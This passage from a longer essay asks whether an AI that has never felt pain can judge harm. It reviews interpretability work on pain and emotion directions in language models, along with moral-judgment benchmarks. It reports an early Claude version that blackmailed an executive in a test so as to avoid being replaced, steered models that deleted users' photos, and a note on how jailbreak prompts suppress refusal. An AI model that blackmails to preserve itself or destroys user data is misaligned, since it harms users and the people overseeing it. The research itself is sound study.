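Something close to this may have happened to Krista and Tatiana, conjoined twins whose brains are connected by a band of tissue. In one film that Atiq describes, Krista reports that her sister has a headache, and immediately afterwards both girls howl together. But after a sledging accident, Krista said that she had felt her sister's pain and that it hadn't hurt her. Atiq suggests that the connection may not have carried all of the feeling, but says he isn't sure what to make of the case.

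One objection is that Anna could end the pain by breaking the connection and leaving Ben to suffer. Atiq replies that she would then be giving up knowledge for comfort, much as people do when they believe whatever is pleasant. She can end the pain and keep the knowledge only by helping Ben. This explains what is wrong with looking away, but it will persuade only people who care about knowing the truth. Atiq accepts this, but thinks he can still use the argument to reach people who are proud of seeing clearly and think morality is a fraud.

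On this account almost everyone is ignorant of other people's suffering, including people who have been in pain all their lives. But Atiq argues that the distress people feel when they empathise roughly imitates acquaintance with the other person's suffering, because it is unpleasant too. A model that feels nothing can't produce even this imitation. Yet Atiq also allows that people can know truths about others' pain without acquaintance, perhaps including truths about its value. So his argument mainly concerns whether a judge would care about Ben's pain, and it gives little reason to expect the judge to be wrong about how bad the pain is.

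### What a judge without pain might get wrong

If Mary gains only a new way of knowing something she already knew, a judge that has never felt pain could reach the same verdicts as anyone else. It would know from others that a burn is bad, roughly how bad, and that this is a reason not to cause one. If asked to justify a verdict, it would eventually have to cite other people's reports. A colour-blind electrician similarly relies on a meter to check his wires, and we don't usually think his wiring is worse for it.

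If Mary also learns how bad pain is, a judge without that knowledge could misjudge how pain compares with other harms, even if it got simple cases right. In the earlier example of two treatments, Treatment 1 was the better choice only if the harm to each patient from six weeks of severe pain was less than about 6 per cent of the value of surviving.

A judge that knows only that pain is bad knows only that the pain should count for more than zero. Suppose it should really count for 9 per cent, so that Treatment 2 is better. A judge that put it at 3 per cent would recommend Treatment 1, even if it had the survival rates right and sincerely agreed that severe pain is bad.

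People who have felt severe pain can make the same error, and a judge that looked up what former patients had said might well do better than a doctor who relied on the memory of his own broken leg. A judge that has never felt pain is weakest when there are no former patients to consult, as in the first trial of a new treatment. It could still ask participants each day how they feel and revise its estimate accordingly.

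## How language models represent pain and harm internally

Most of the language model studies described so far judged the models by their answers, which can come from a general concept of pain or from having read something similar thousands of times. To look for the difference, researchers can find the activity inside a model that goes with a concept and then change it. Some of this work on pain grew out of a simple game.

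### Trading points for pain

Hermit crabs tolerate stronger electric shocks before leaving a good shell than before leaving a poor one. According to Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?*, this trade-off suggests that the crabs feel something like pain. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) devised a similar test for language models in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*.

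Researchers told nine models to pick 1, 2 or 3, which would earn them that many points, and to score as many points as possible. But they also told the models that picking 3 would bring "a momentary feeling of pain". They varied the stated strength of the pain, either from 1 to 10 or in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", and ran each version 50 times.

When the instructions didn't mention pain, every model always picked 3. When they rated pain on the number scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly picked 3 while the pain was slight, and mostly gave up points to avoid it once it passed a certain level. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain whatever its strength, perhaps because of Google's efforts to make them safe.

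Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but went back to picking 3, the painful option, when the pain was "excruciating", as if that were milder. Newer models may not make this mistake, but it shows that a system can treat pain as bad and still rank pains wrongly.

The game can't show whether the models feel pain. Jonathan Birch, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that even if a system says it is in pain, "we can't simply infer that there is any actual pain". Keeling and colleagues offer one cautious reading, in which the models represent how strongly pain would motivate a person and use this when a task requires them to imitate one. Such a representation could be very useful for judging harm. But the models might have learned only that the word "pain" marks an option to avoid, and their choices alone can't rule that out.

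### Finding a direction and steering with it

As a model reads, it computes a long list of numbers for each word or fragment of a word, and it revises the list at every layer. Researchers usually look for a concept in these lists in four steps:

1. Write two sets of texts that differ in the concept but are otherwise as alike as possible, such as sentences about painful and painless events.
2. Run both sets through the model and record the lists of numbers at one layer.
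3. Average the lists for each set, then subtract one average from the other. The result is the concept's direction.
4. Check whether the direction picks out the concept in new texts. Then add it to the model's numbers while the model is running, or remove it, and see whether the model behaves differently.

A language model represents a sentence as lists of thousands of numbers, but two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the painful sentences average (5, 2) and the painless ones (1, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (4, 0), so only the first number distinguishes the two groups. To score a new sentence, researchers multiply its numbers by the matching numbers in the direction and add up the results. A sentence at (4, 7) scores 16 and one at (1, 7) scores 4, so the first is more like the painful sentences. Researchers can also add the direction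 to a sentence's numbers, which they call steering. This changes (1, 7) to (5, 7), and the model's later layers then process an ordinary sentence much as if it were about pain.

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) examined and steered Google's Gemma 2 9B as it played the points game. The model's internal activations perfectly separated the pain and pleasure versions from the earliest layers, but one version contained the word "pain" and the other "pleasure", and simple word counts could also largely separate them. The steering result is more informative. Adding the pain-to-pleasure direction to the activations changed how strongly the model favoured 2 over 3, so the information affected its choice.

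### Emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a similar method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. They asked the model to write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, with 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics. They then computed a direction for each emotion from these stories.

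One of their tests resembles the example of the runner's shin. A user writes that they just took some Tylenol (paracetamol), their pain is gone and they feel great, and asks for help getting more. The researchers changed only the dose, from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000. In the later layers, the "terrified" direction became more active at the higher dose. The user was cheerful and hadn't asked whether the dose was safe, so the model seems to have registered the danger on its own.

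The directions also affected the model's choices. The model compared 64 activities in pairs, from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people, and its choices were used to rank them with Elo scores, the system used for chess players. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. In another test, an early version of the model played an office assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 22 per cent of unsteered runs. Steering with "desperate" made blackmail substantially more common, and steering with "calm" made it much rarer.

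Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" and stress that they don't imply experience. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that even this term may go too far, because the directions change the model's output but don't reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes the results as evidence of emotion concepts, not complete emotions. Concepts may be what matters for whether a model can judge harm.

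### Words or meanings?

A direction might track words instead of emotions. A program could recognise desperation in a story from words about a man's arrest, his lost job and his wife leaving him, without having any concept of desperation. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested this with word embeddings, which Lewis and colleagues had used for animals. Averaging the embeddings of the words in a text was enough to identify its emotion, even on new topics. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the score by only about one point.

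Keeping emotion words out of the texts, as *Do LLMs “Feel”?* also did, is therefore not enough to answer the objection. The Tylenol test answers it better. Its two messages differ by one digit, which would barely change an average of their words. The difference in the "terrified" direction grew only in the layers where the model had combined the dose with the rest of the message. Negation gives similar evidence. In early layers, the direction for an emotion was active whether users said they felt the emotion or said they didn't, but by the later layers its activation had fallen almost to zero for users who said they didn't.

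Steering a model along a direction is weaker evidence that the direction represents pain or harm if it only makes the text gloomier, because a direction that tracked gloomy words would do the same. The evidence is more convincing when steering changes the model's choice between options whose wording stays the same.

### A direction for pain

None of this work isolated pain from other bad things. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) tried to do so in *The Pain Axis*, using 25 models that anyone can download and alter, most of which take only text. They wrote 200 sentences, half of them about five kinds of pain: physical, psychological, social, moral (such as having to act against one's values) and cognitive (such as failing repeatedly). The other half covered fear, anger and disgust, things going badly in the world, painless bodily sensations such as sunlight on the skin, and neutral facts. They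 subtracted the models' average internal activations for the second half from those for the first, and called the resulting direction the pain axis.

A randomly chosen painful sentence scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen sentence from the others between 93 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The result held for models that had only learned to predict text, so later training as an assistant didn't create the direction.

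One control, made up of sentences about injuries in which the person feels no pain, comes close to describing people with congenital insensitivity to pain (CIP). In every model, these sentences scored below the painful ones but above all the other controls, so the direction mostly tracks pain but also slightly tracks injury. A model that distinguishes a burn from the pain it causes has part of what it needs to tell harm from suffering.

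Much of what the models represent about pain is a general sense that something is bad, and a smaller part is specific to pain. The researchers subtracted fear and negative emotion when they built the pain axis, which kept it from closely resembling either. When they instead built every direction by comparison with neutral sentences alone, the similarity between pain and negative emotion rose from 0.21 to 0.77, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

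Word statistics also explain a good deal, since a pain direction built from word embeddings ranked painful sentences above the controls 84 to 88 per cent of the time. But in the language models, painful sentences scored much lower when they were about someone else ("she" instead of "I"), while in the embeddings they mostly did not.

### Buttons that delete photographs

To test how the pain axis affects choices, Tagliabue and colleagues had three of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models choose between two buttons, one of them destructive. They first trained the models to stop replying that an AI feels no pain, because otherwise the larger ones hardly engaged with the task. The table shows how often the middle-sized model, with 32 billion parameters, picked the destructive button.

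| Destructive button and its alternative | No steering | Random direction | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or flip a switch connected to nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a desk lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a desk lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

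(A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it work, so deleting them destroys the model.)

These effects are very large. The steered model still answered factual questions as well as before, and it almost never chose to send the user a false answer. The results with random directions show that disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the effect, and the desk lamp results clearly distinguish pain from sadness.

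Steering seems to draw the model towards whichever option mentions harm, whatever the question. When one button offered relief from pain with no drawback and the other did nothing, the steered model picked relief 56 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the unsteered model. The researchers also asked which of two buttons would be better to press and which would be worse. On 52 per cent of prompts, the steered model named the harmful button both times. Neither lashing out nor trying to escape explains these results.

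The effect also depended on steering strength. At half strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, choices depended on which button came first. In 140 conversations in which the user insulted, dismissed or manipulated the model, the pain axis became active, but without steering the model never chose to delete the photos in 560 tries. The paper's subtitle, *LLMs Represent Self-Directed Harm and Act on It*, is therefore too strong for ordinary conversations.

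Removing the pain axis left 24 of the 25 models answering hostile messages much as before. This was a weak test, since the models had shown no distress beforehand, but it gave no evidence that they need the pain axis to respond normally.

The experiments show that a model can learn a concept of pain from text and that this concept is connected to its choices, but the connection can work in the wrong way. Evoking this concept made the model far more likely to delete a parent's photographs of their children, whereas thinking of pain would make a good judge less likely to do so.

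### Asking a model what it is carrying

If steering puts a model into something like a state of pain, the model can perhaps report it. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, added the pain direction to models while they did neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. The models could answer pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotion, or nothing. He tested one Llama model and two Qwen models, plus versions of the Qwen models with extra training from Tagliabue and colleagues.

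A steered model's answer to the task contains gloomier words, so the model might infer from that text alone that something was wrong. To control for this, Ferrara gave the model the same conversation again without steering and asked the same question. Any extra reports of pain in the steered version would have to come from the model's internal state. He also included runs with no steering and runs steered along random directions that disturbed the output equally.

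The models almost never named pain. Three of the set-ups, each tested with three ways of asking and four steering strengths, gave 36 combinations, and in 35 of them no model named pain. In the other, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, but also did so in 3 of the same 120 from the text alone. The larger Qwen model didn't name pain in any of 2,880 steered trials.

A model might need to be in a state to report it, so Ferrara also kept the steering on during the question and the reply. At about the strength that Tagliabue and colleagues had used, models named pain in at most 1.9 per cent of reports. At a much higher strength, they often stopped answering properly and wrote lines like "I'm a fake, I'm a fraud". They wrote much the same when he asked them about a neutral passage on a kitchen table, so these lines weren't reports about themselves. In one set-up, a Qwen model named pain 2.2 percentage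 points more often when asked about itself than when asked about such a passage. No other set-up showed a clear excess of pain reports about the model itself.

A simple classifier could tell pain from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy by reading the model's internal activations just before it reported its state, so the information was already there. The models that Ferrara trained on examples could then name the state correctly on every new task. Steering still changed the models' choices. In Ferrara's version of the button task, the larger Qwen model deleted the photographs instead of turning on a lamp in 80 to 83 per cent of trials, close to the original result.

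A model's report is a poor guide to this state, unlike a patient's own rating of pain. A model's denial that it is in pain doesn't show that the direction is inactive. Even when the direction is active, the model may feel nothing, which might be why it reports no pain. The brain's "pain matrix" can respond even in people with congenital insensitivity to pain (CIP), so its activity doesn't prove that someone feels pain. Activity inside a language model is even weaker evidence, because a model works so differently from a brain.

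### Recognising a harmful request and refusing it

The pain axis concerns suffering more than harm. Work on harm has mostly studied requests that a model should refuse, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent harmfulness separately from the direction that makes them refuse. Researchers already knew of the refusal direction, and many had assumed that it also represented harmfulness.

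When Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction, models came to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Adding the refusal direction tended to make models refuse without changing their judgement of whether the request was harmful. The researchers also found that a model can judge a request harmless internally and still refuse it, so a refusal isn't proof that the model has recognised a harm.

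The separation between recognising harm and refusing also creates a weakness. According to *HARC* (2026), prompts written to get round a model's safety training work by suppressing both directions before the model starts its answer. Its remedy is further training that links the two directions, so that the model refuses more reliably when it recognises harm.

"Harmful" has a narrow meaning in this research. A direction computed from requests that models should refuse may represent something like "requests that an assistant turns down", which leaves out most of the ways people become worse off. An assistant shouldn't refuse to write a marathon plan, but a plan that makes no allowance for a runner's aching shin could still harm the runner. Zhao and colleagues showed that models separate judging from refusing, but not that the models' judgement covers harms like this.

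### Whose pain the direction covers

A judge of harm mostly needs to recognise pain in others, and the pain axis is a surprisingly poor measure of that. Tagliabue and colleagues measured the axis in 420 short conversations, on a scale where zero is the average. It averaged +0.43 when the user mistreated the model and −0.60 when the user was suffering. The lowest score, −1.43, was for conversations with users in physical pain, such as from a broken arm or a kidney stone, which scored below even casual chat.

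The models still seem to represent other people's distress, including the pain of the kidney stone, but in another way. Activity along the directions for fear and negative emotion was higher when users were suffering than when users mistreated the model. Sofroniew and colleagues found something similar in Claude, which has separate directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and of the other person in the conversation. The same pattern appeared in dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2", so these directions aren't tied to the user or the assistant.

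It is less clear that the pain axis represents harm to the model itself. When Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the assistant was cruel to the user, the axis was just as active just before the user replied. It may therefore track harm to whoever is about to speak. Ferrara compared identical insults aimed at the assistant, a coworker or the user. Insults to the assistant scored highest in some early and middle layers, but those aimed at others did in the late layers.

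The best evidence on unusual victims comes from a test designed for another purpose, in which models played characters whom the other speaker mistreated. Scores on the pain axis averaged +0.57 for a nurse called Maria, +0.60 for a talking dog and +0.59 for a talking teapot. The models may not have fully taken on these characters, and anything that talks in a story can usually be hurt in that story. Still, the results give no sign that the scores depend on whether the victim could actually feel pain.

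The sentences that defined the direction were all about "I", "he", "she" or "they", and described experiences that people often write about. They can't show whether the direction would pick out pain in a lobster in a pot, a newborn baby or a patient who is awake but paralysed during an operation. The paralysed patient would be an especially good test. Researchers could describe the same operation twice without mentioning pain, once with a drug that removes it and once with a drug that only stops the patient from moving, and check whether the model's numbers along that direction differ.

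## How well language models judge harm in unfamiliar cases

A model can represent pain internally and still misjudge who is being hurt or how badly, so a more direct test of its judgment is to give it cases and check its answers. The results so far depend heavily on how familiar the cases are and on what researchers count as a right answer.

### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a system called Delphi online, where anyone could type in an action and get a short moral verdict. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper that introduced Delphi, reports that the system was a language model trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Crowdworkers, who are paid to do short tasks online, had made these judgements for earlier datasets.

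Delphi did well on situations like those it had learned from. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it matched crowdworkers' verdicts on 92.8 per cent of examples kept out of its training, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4. Delphi could also take some account of context. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing a bear to save a child was okay, and that killing a bear to please a child was wrong.

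But small changes in a question could produce odd verdicts. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi labeled becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi judged it fine to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, and visitors to the website soon got it to produce racist and pro-genocidal statements. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of a question that people can easily reason through but Delphi may get wrong. Delphi may have learned that creating jobs usually makes an action sound better without learning how little harm that benefit can excuse.

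The researchers also gave Delphi about 8,000 statements, each saying that a particular group of people has a particular human right. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of them, most often when the group was poor or homeless people. Changing the wording to say that people *should* have the right reduced disagreement to 0.2 per cent. Part of that drop is reasonable, because "poor people have the right to own property" could be read as a claim about how the world is.

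Delphi's verdicts also didn't distinguish harm from wrongdoing. It answered "it's bad" both to helping a friend spread fake news and to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that the allergic person isn't doing anything unethical. The milk harms the drinker, but a learner that sees only the word "bad" can't tell that harm from a wrong. The paper also argued that such a system could at best mimic the people whose judgements it had learned from, who were mostly white Americans.

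### Predicting verdicts and reasoning well

A system can match people's verdicts without reasoning well about them. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) give an analogy from arithmetic in *Discerning What Matters*. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would repeat their mistakes, such as those that come from believing division always makes a number smaller.

People make such mistakes about pain too. Nurses and doctors underestimate patients' pain, especially when it has no visible cause, and a model that perfectly predicted their estimates would underestimate it just as badly. So high agreement with people is weak evidence that a model judges pain well, and it is weakest for patients who show no sign of pain.

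A second problem with agreement on familiar cases is that the model may have read the answers. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models agreed with people about real dilemmas when most people agreed with each other. When people were divided, the models failed to capture the range of opinion and relied on a narrower set of values than people did. Written opinion is probably also most consistent on the cases where people agree, so a model could do well on them by repeating what it has read.

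In 2026 Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, proposed a better standard in *Nature*. Their paper, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, distinguishes moral performance, or producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, or producing them because of morally relevant considerations. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one co-author works, gives allocating organ transplants as an example of a decision that would call for moral competence.

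*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three difficulties that Haas and colleagues raise in showing that a model is morally competent. The model may be reproducing patterns from its training text instead of reasoning, which they call the facsimile problem. Moral questions usually depend on many considerations. A single model can also answer from several contradictory moral standpoints.

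*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. All but one asked the models for verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference answer, such as the opinion of crowdworkers or experts. Only 33 asked for reasons, and none checked whether those reasons had produced the verdict. Almost all the papers used cases that someone had already edited to bring out the morally important facts, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and testing it on the rest.

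None of this requires a competent judge to have felt pain, since someone with congenital insensitivity to pain (CIP) can also reason from the right considerations. But a model's verdict alone can't show whether the model reasoned from them.

### Tidy cases and messy ones

In a study first released in 2025, Kilov and colleagues compared six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with members of the public. Both groups read short stories and had to list the morally relevant facts themselves, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what other information would help. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of these five tasks.

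The first experiment used 12 stories from published research. Four of the six models were significantly better than the public at picking out the facts that mattered, and no model was significantly worse at anything. The researchers' estimates imply that GPT-4o's list of facts would beat a person's about 58 per cent of the time.

The second experiment used 12 stories from an unpublished collection, with morally loaded language removed and the important facts left among irrelevant details. Three models were now significantly worse than the public at identifying the important facts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list would beat a person's only about 41 per cent of the time. Two models were also worse at weighing the facts. But none was detectably worse at explaining why the facts mattered or at reaching a conclusion, so the models seem to have struggled mostly with finding the important facts.

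The second experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether the models struggled because the stories were new, were cluttered or lacked words like "cruel". The researchers also compared the models with the best human answer to each story, which set a high standard. The people comparing the answers rated those of professional philosophers no higher than anyone else's, perhaps because philosophers are no better at this or because the raters couldn't recognise a better answer.

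Newer models seem to be better at handling distracting material. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on a set of 1,000 moral cases called MORPH-1K. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, then did so again after the researchers had added an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated earlier chat. The researchers scored how similar the two lists were in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. The averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69.

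The clutter didn't change the lists much, but the lists could still have been wrong. As the researchers acknowledge, a model that gave the same vague list every time would look perfectly stable. So would a model that overlooked someone who was suffering silently in both the plain and cluttered versions of a case.

For a benchmark called MoReBench, philosophers wrote a checklist of points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Leading models' answers covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of them. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that this result is too pessimistic. When they asked three leading models to write checklists themselves, these contained 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar also judged 44 per cent of the philosophers' points to be too specific. After they rewrote these in more general terms, the average score for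 answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The first result is more convincing because people and models did the same task. The second depends on GPT-5.4's judgment of which criteria were too specific, and the rewritten test barely separates strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Either small models have already learned most of what the test covers, as Zhu and Lazar think, or the looser criteria are too easy to meet.

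Their comparison also gives some direct evidence about harm. In 100 of the dilemmas, they counted the points that appeared in only one of the two checklists. On consequences, harm and benefit, the philosophers and the models each made about 900 points that the other had missed. The models mentioned humiliation or shame 47 times where the philosophers had not, and the reverse happened only 4 times. This is surprising because models seldom mention inner states when they list what a word brings to mind, but asking for a moral checklist strongly prompts them to think about how people feel.

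### When one word should change the answer

A judge of harm has to respond to some small changes in a description and ignore others. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested the first ability. They changed a few letters or words in 30 moral scenarios from earlier psychology studies to alter the meaning greatly. One group of Americans rated the original scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and another group rated the new ones. Four models rated both sets.

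On the original scenarios, the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the reworded ones, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. The rewording moved people's ratings by 2.2 points on average, but GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.4. The table shows four of the changes.

| What the person did | People's rating, before and after | GPT-4o-mini's rating, before and after |
|---|---|---|
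| Lashed a pony with a whip, or with a blade of grass | −1.96, −1.10 | −3.58, −3.56 |
| Shook a crying baby until it suffered brain damage, or a baby doll until its battery died | −3.49, −1.62 | −4.00, −3.46 |
| Closed a lift door on an elderly neighbour, or on an elderly mosquito | −2.36, 1.22 | −3.47, −3.28 |
| Found an expensive briefcase and looked for its owner, or for its key | 3.36, −0.47 | 3.64, 3.74 |

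The model probably got both the pony and the briefcase examples wrong because it responded to a familiar sentence and missed the word that changed it. Never having felt pain is a less likely explanation. People with CIP can't feel pain either, but they know that a blade of grass can't injure a pony, and nobody feels any pain in the briefcase example.

These four models are now old, and three of them came out in 2024 or earlier. The people also disagreed much more about the strange new scenarios than about the originals, so their average is a less reliable standard for the new ones. The experiment is most useful for showing how to diagnose a model's error by checking whether it makes the same error on other subjects.

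Other researchers have tested changes that should not affect a model's judgement. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models about 14 dilemmas, sometimes proposing that people should take an action and sometimes that they should not. Small models endorsed the action 24 per cent of the time with the first wording and up to 100 per cent with the second. People who read a sample of the answers confirmed the reversals but found that sorting every answer into "agree" or "disagree" had exaggerated them. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added "while we were having breakfast" to an account of a family conversation about an inheritance. Trivial additions like this one reversed 6.9 per cent of verdicts.

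A model can also list the right facts and still make an unstable moral judgement. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional stories shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. MORPH-1K used stories from the same set and found that models' lists of relevant features hardly changed. The two studies used different models, and only Shaw and colleagues measured the final judgement.

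A model that paid no attention to small changes would correctly ignore breakfast every time but miss the blade of grass, so a test of harm needs both kinds of case.

These wording errors seem to have little to do with never having felt pain. An error caused by lack of experience should be worse for pain than for theft or broken promises, and worse for unfamiliar sensations than for toothache. It should also persist when researchers reword the case. People with CIP might make the same error, as when they gave low ratings to silent accidents.

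### Severity, animals and harm mentioned in passing

Such errors should be easiest to find in judgements of how bad a harm is, but there is little evidence on those judgements. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) had a model compare harms two at a time and used the answers to place every harm on a single scale of severity. The scale matched the model's choices for 98 per cent of the pairs. The model was therefore very consistent, but a model can be consistent and still rank harms wrongly, for example by always judging a paper cut to be worse than a broken wrist.

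In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025), people ranked pieces of text by how discriminatory, offensive, dangerous or invasive of privacy they were. This is very different from ranking injuries by how much they hurt.

No published test seems to compare a model's ranking of unfamiliar pains with the ratings of people who have felt them. Researchers could adapt the design of *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), which had eight models and 175 disabled people in the United States and India rate how ableist various comments were. For pain, the human raters would be patients who had experienced both of the conditions they were comparing. Medical trials could supply the unfamiliar cases. A model could predict how unpleasant a new treatment would be before the trial began, when no results existed for its training data to include, and researchers could compare the prediction with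 what participants later reported.

Animals have received more attention. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) introduces ANIMA, a set of 26 questions about animal welfare, some about new or fictional species. These species resemble the invented objects that blind people judged, because the model's training data can't include examples of how people treat an animal that doesn't exist.

However, ANIMA scores compassion, not accuracy about what an animal feels. In a related set of questions described in *Assert, don't describe* (2026), the model chooses between an answer that favours the animal and one that acknowledges the animal's interests but decides against it. A farmer who understood how much a procedure hurt a calf might still choose the second answer, while a model that knew nothing about calves would choose the first if it had learned to side with animals.

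Some tests about animal welfare also leave the harm unstated. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) gives models a booking task in which the trip may harm animals, though the request doesn't mention this. It also describes MANTA, a benchmark that puts animal welfare into ordinary-sounding questions and scores whether the model raises it unprompted. MANTA then tests whether the model keeps to its view over three rounds of pushback.

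These designs would work just as well for pain in people. A test could give a model the runner's request from the opening section, or ask it to help write an email that mentions chest pain. None of the tests described here does this. Kilov and colleagues came closest with stories full of irrelevant detail, but they told the models to look for morally important facts.

### Two patients in a hospital

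A good test would have to separate harm from its visible signs, as in this invented case. Tom is having part of his bowel removed. A drug has relaxed his muscles so completely that he can't move, and twenty minutes ago someone accidentally disconnected the pump that delivers his anaesthetic. He lies still, with a slack face. In the next room, a nurse is taking a splinter out of Priya's thumb, and Priya is yelling. The model has to judge who needs help more urgently.

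A judge that relied on displays of distress would choose Priya, but one that reasoned from causes would start with what each drug does. The muscle relaxant blocks signals from Tom's nerves to his muscles, but not from the wound to his brain. With the anaesthetic wearing off, he may be awake and in terrible pain with no way to show it. The second judge would therefore send someone to Tom immediately. It wouldn't dismiss Priya, since she might be frightened or have a deeper injury than anyone realised, but she can tell the nurse what is wrong.

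Choosing Tom wouldn't prove much, because the model may have read about patients like him. To find out what the choice depends on, researchers could write four versions of Tom's operation and ask the model to rate his pain from 0 to 10 in each. The ratings below are made up.

| Anaesthetic | Muscle relaxant | What the surgeon sees | Judge relying on display | Judge reasoning from causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
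| Working | Yes | Tom lies still | 1 | 1 |
| Disconnected | Yes | Tom lies still | 1 | 9 |
| Working | No | Tom's arm jerks by reflex | 8 | 1 |
| Disconnected | No | Tom cries out | 8 | 9 |

Two differences in average rating distinguish the judges. The effect of the cause is the average rating with the anaesthetic disconnected minus the average with it working. This is 0 for the judge relying on display and 8 for the judge reasoning from causes. The effect of display is the average rating when Tom moves or cries out minus the average when he lies still. This is 7 for the first judge and 0 for the second. A real model would probably fall between them. If it gave ratings of 1, 5, 3 and 9, the effect of the cause would be 5 and the effect of display 3.

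Outward signs of pain, such as screaming, should count for nothing here only because the judge knows in each version whether the anaesthetic is working. When the cause of a scream is unknown, it is excellent evidence of pain, and a good judge would take it into account.

The next step would be to test the same structure in a case no one has written about. Suppose an invented animal hums when something injures it. One drug silences the organ that hums, and another blocks the nerves that carry signals from the wound. If a model reasons from causes about Tom but relies on the humming to judge the animal's case, it has probably learned a fact about surgery without understanding it well enough to extend it.

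A matching case that doesn't involve pain would help to identify the source of an error. A thief could be emptying a bank account while the alarm is switched off, or a faulty alarm could be ringing while the money is safe. A model that relied on the alarm in this case and the humming in the other would have a general problem with hidden facts. If it got the theft right in several wordings and the animal wrong in all of them, lack of experience would become a more plausible explanation. Giving the same cases to people with CIP and to people who feel pain would show whether people with CIP also made that error.

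All of these versions include a direct question about pain. To test whether a model detects the danger without such a question, researchers could give it the rough notes from Tom's operation, ask it only to correct the spelling, and check whether its reply mentions the pump.

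## Whether recognising harm is enough without being moved by it

A model correcting the spelling in the notes from Tom's operation could recognise that the disconnected pump had left him awake, and still not mention it. The fourth premise of the argument from blindness is that an adequate concept of harm is enough to judge harm adequately. Whether the model's silence counts against that premise depends on what judging involves. If judging that Tom is being harmed requires at least a slight inclination to help him, then knowing what harm is may not be enough.

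### The blind person and the amoralist

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith compared two imaginary people. One has been blind from birth, but a machine lets her feel through her skin what kind of light a surface reflects, so she calls tomatoes red and grass green as reliably as anyone. The other is an amoralist, who calls acts right and wrong just as other people do but has no inclination to do what is right.

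Some people would say that the blind woman has the concept of red, because she applies the word to the right things and does so because of their colour. Others would say that nobody has the concept without having seen colours. Smith pointed out that her skill with the word can't settle this, because both sides already agree that she has it. He thought the same was true of the amoralist. Bromwich's *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* quotes Smith's verdict that amoralists "try to make moral judgements but fail".

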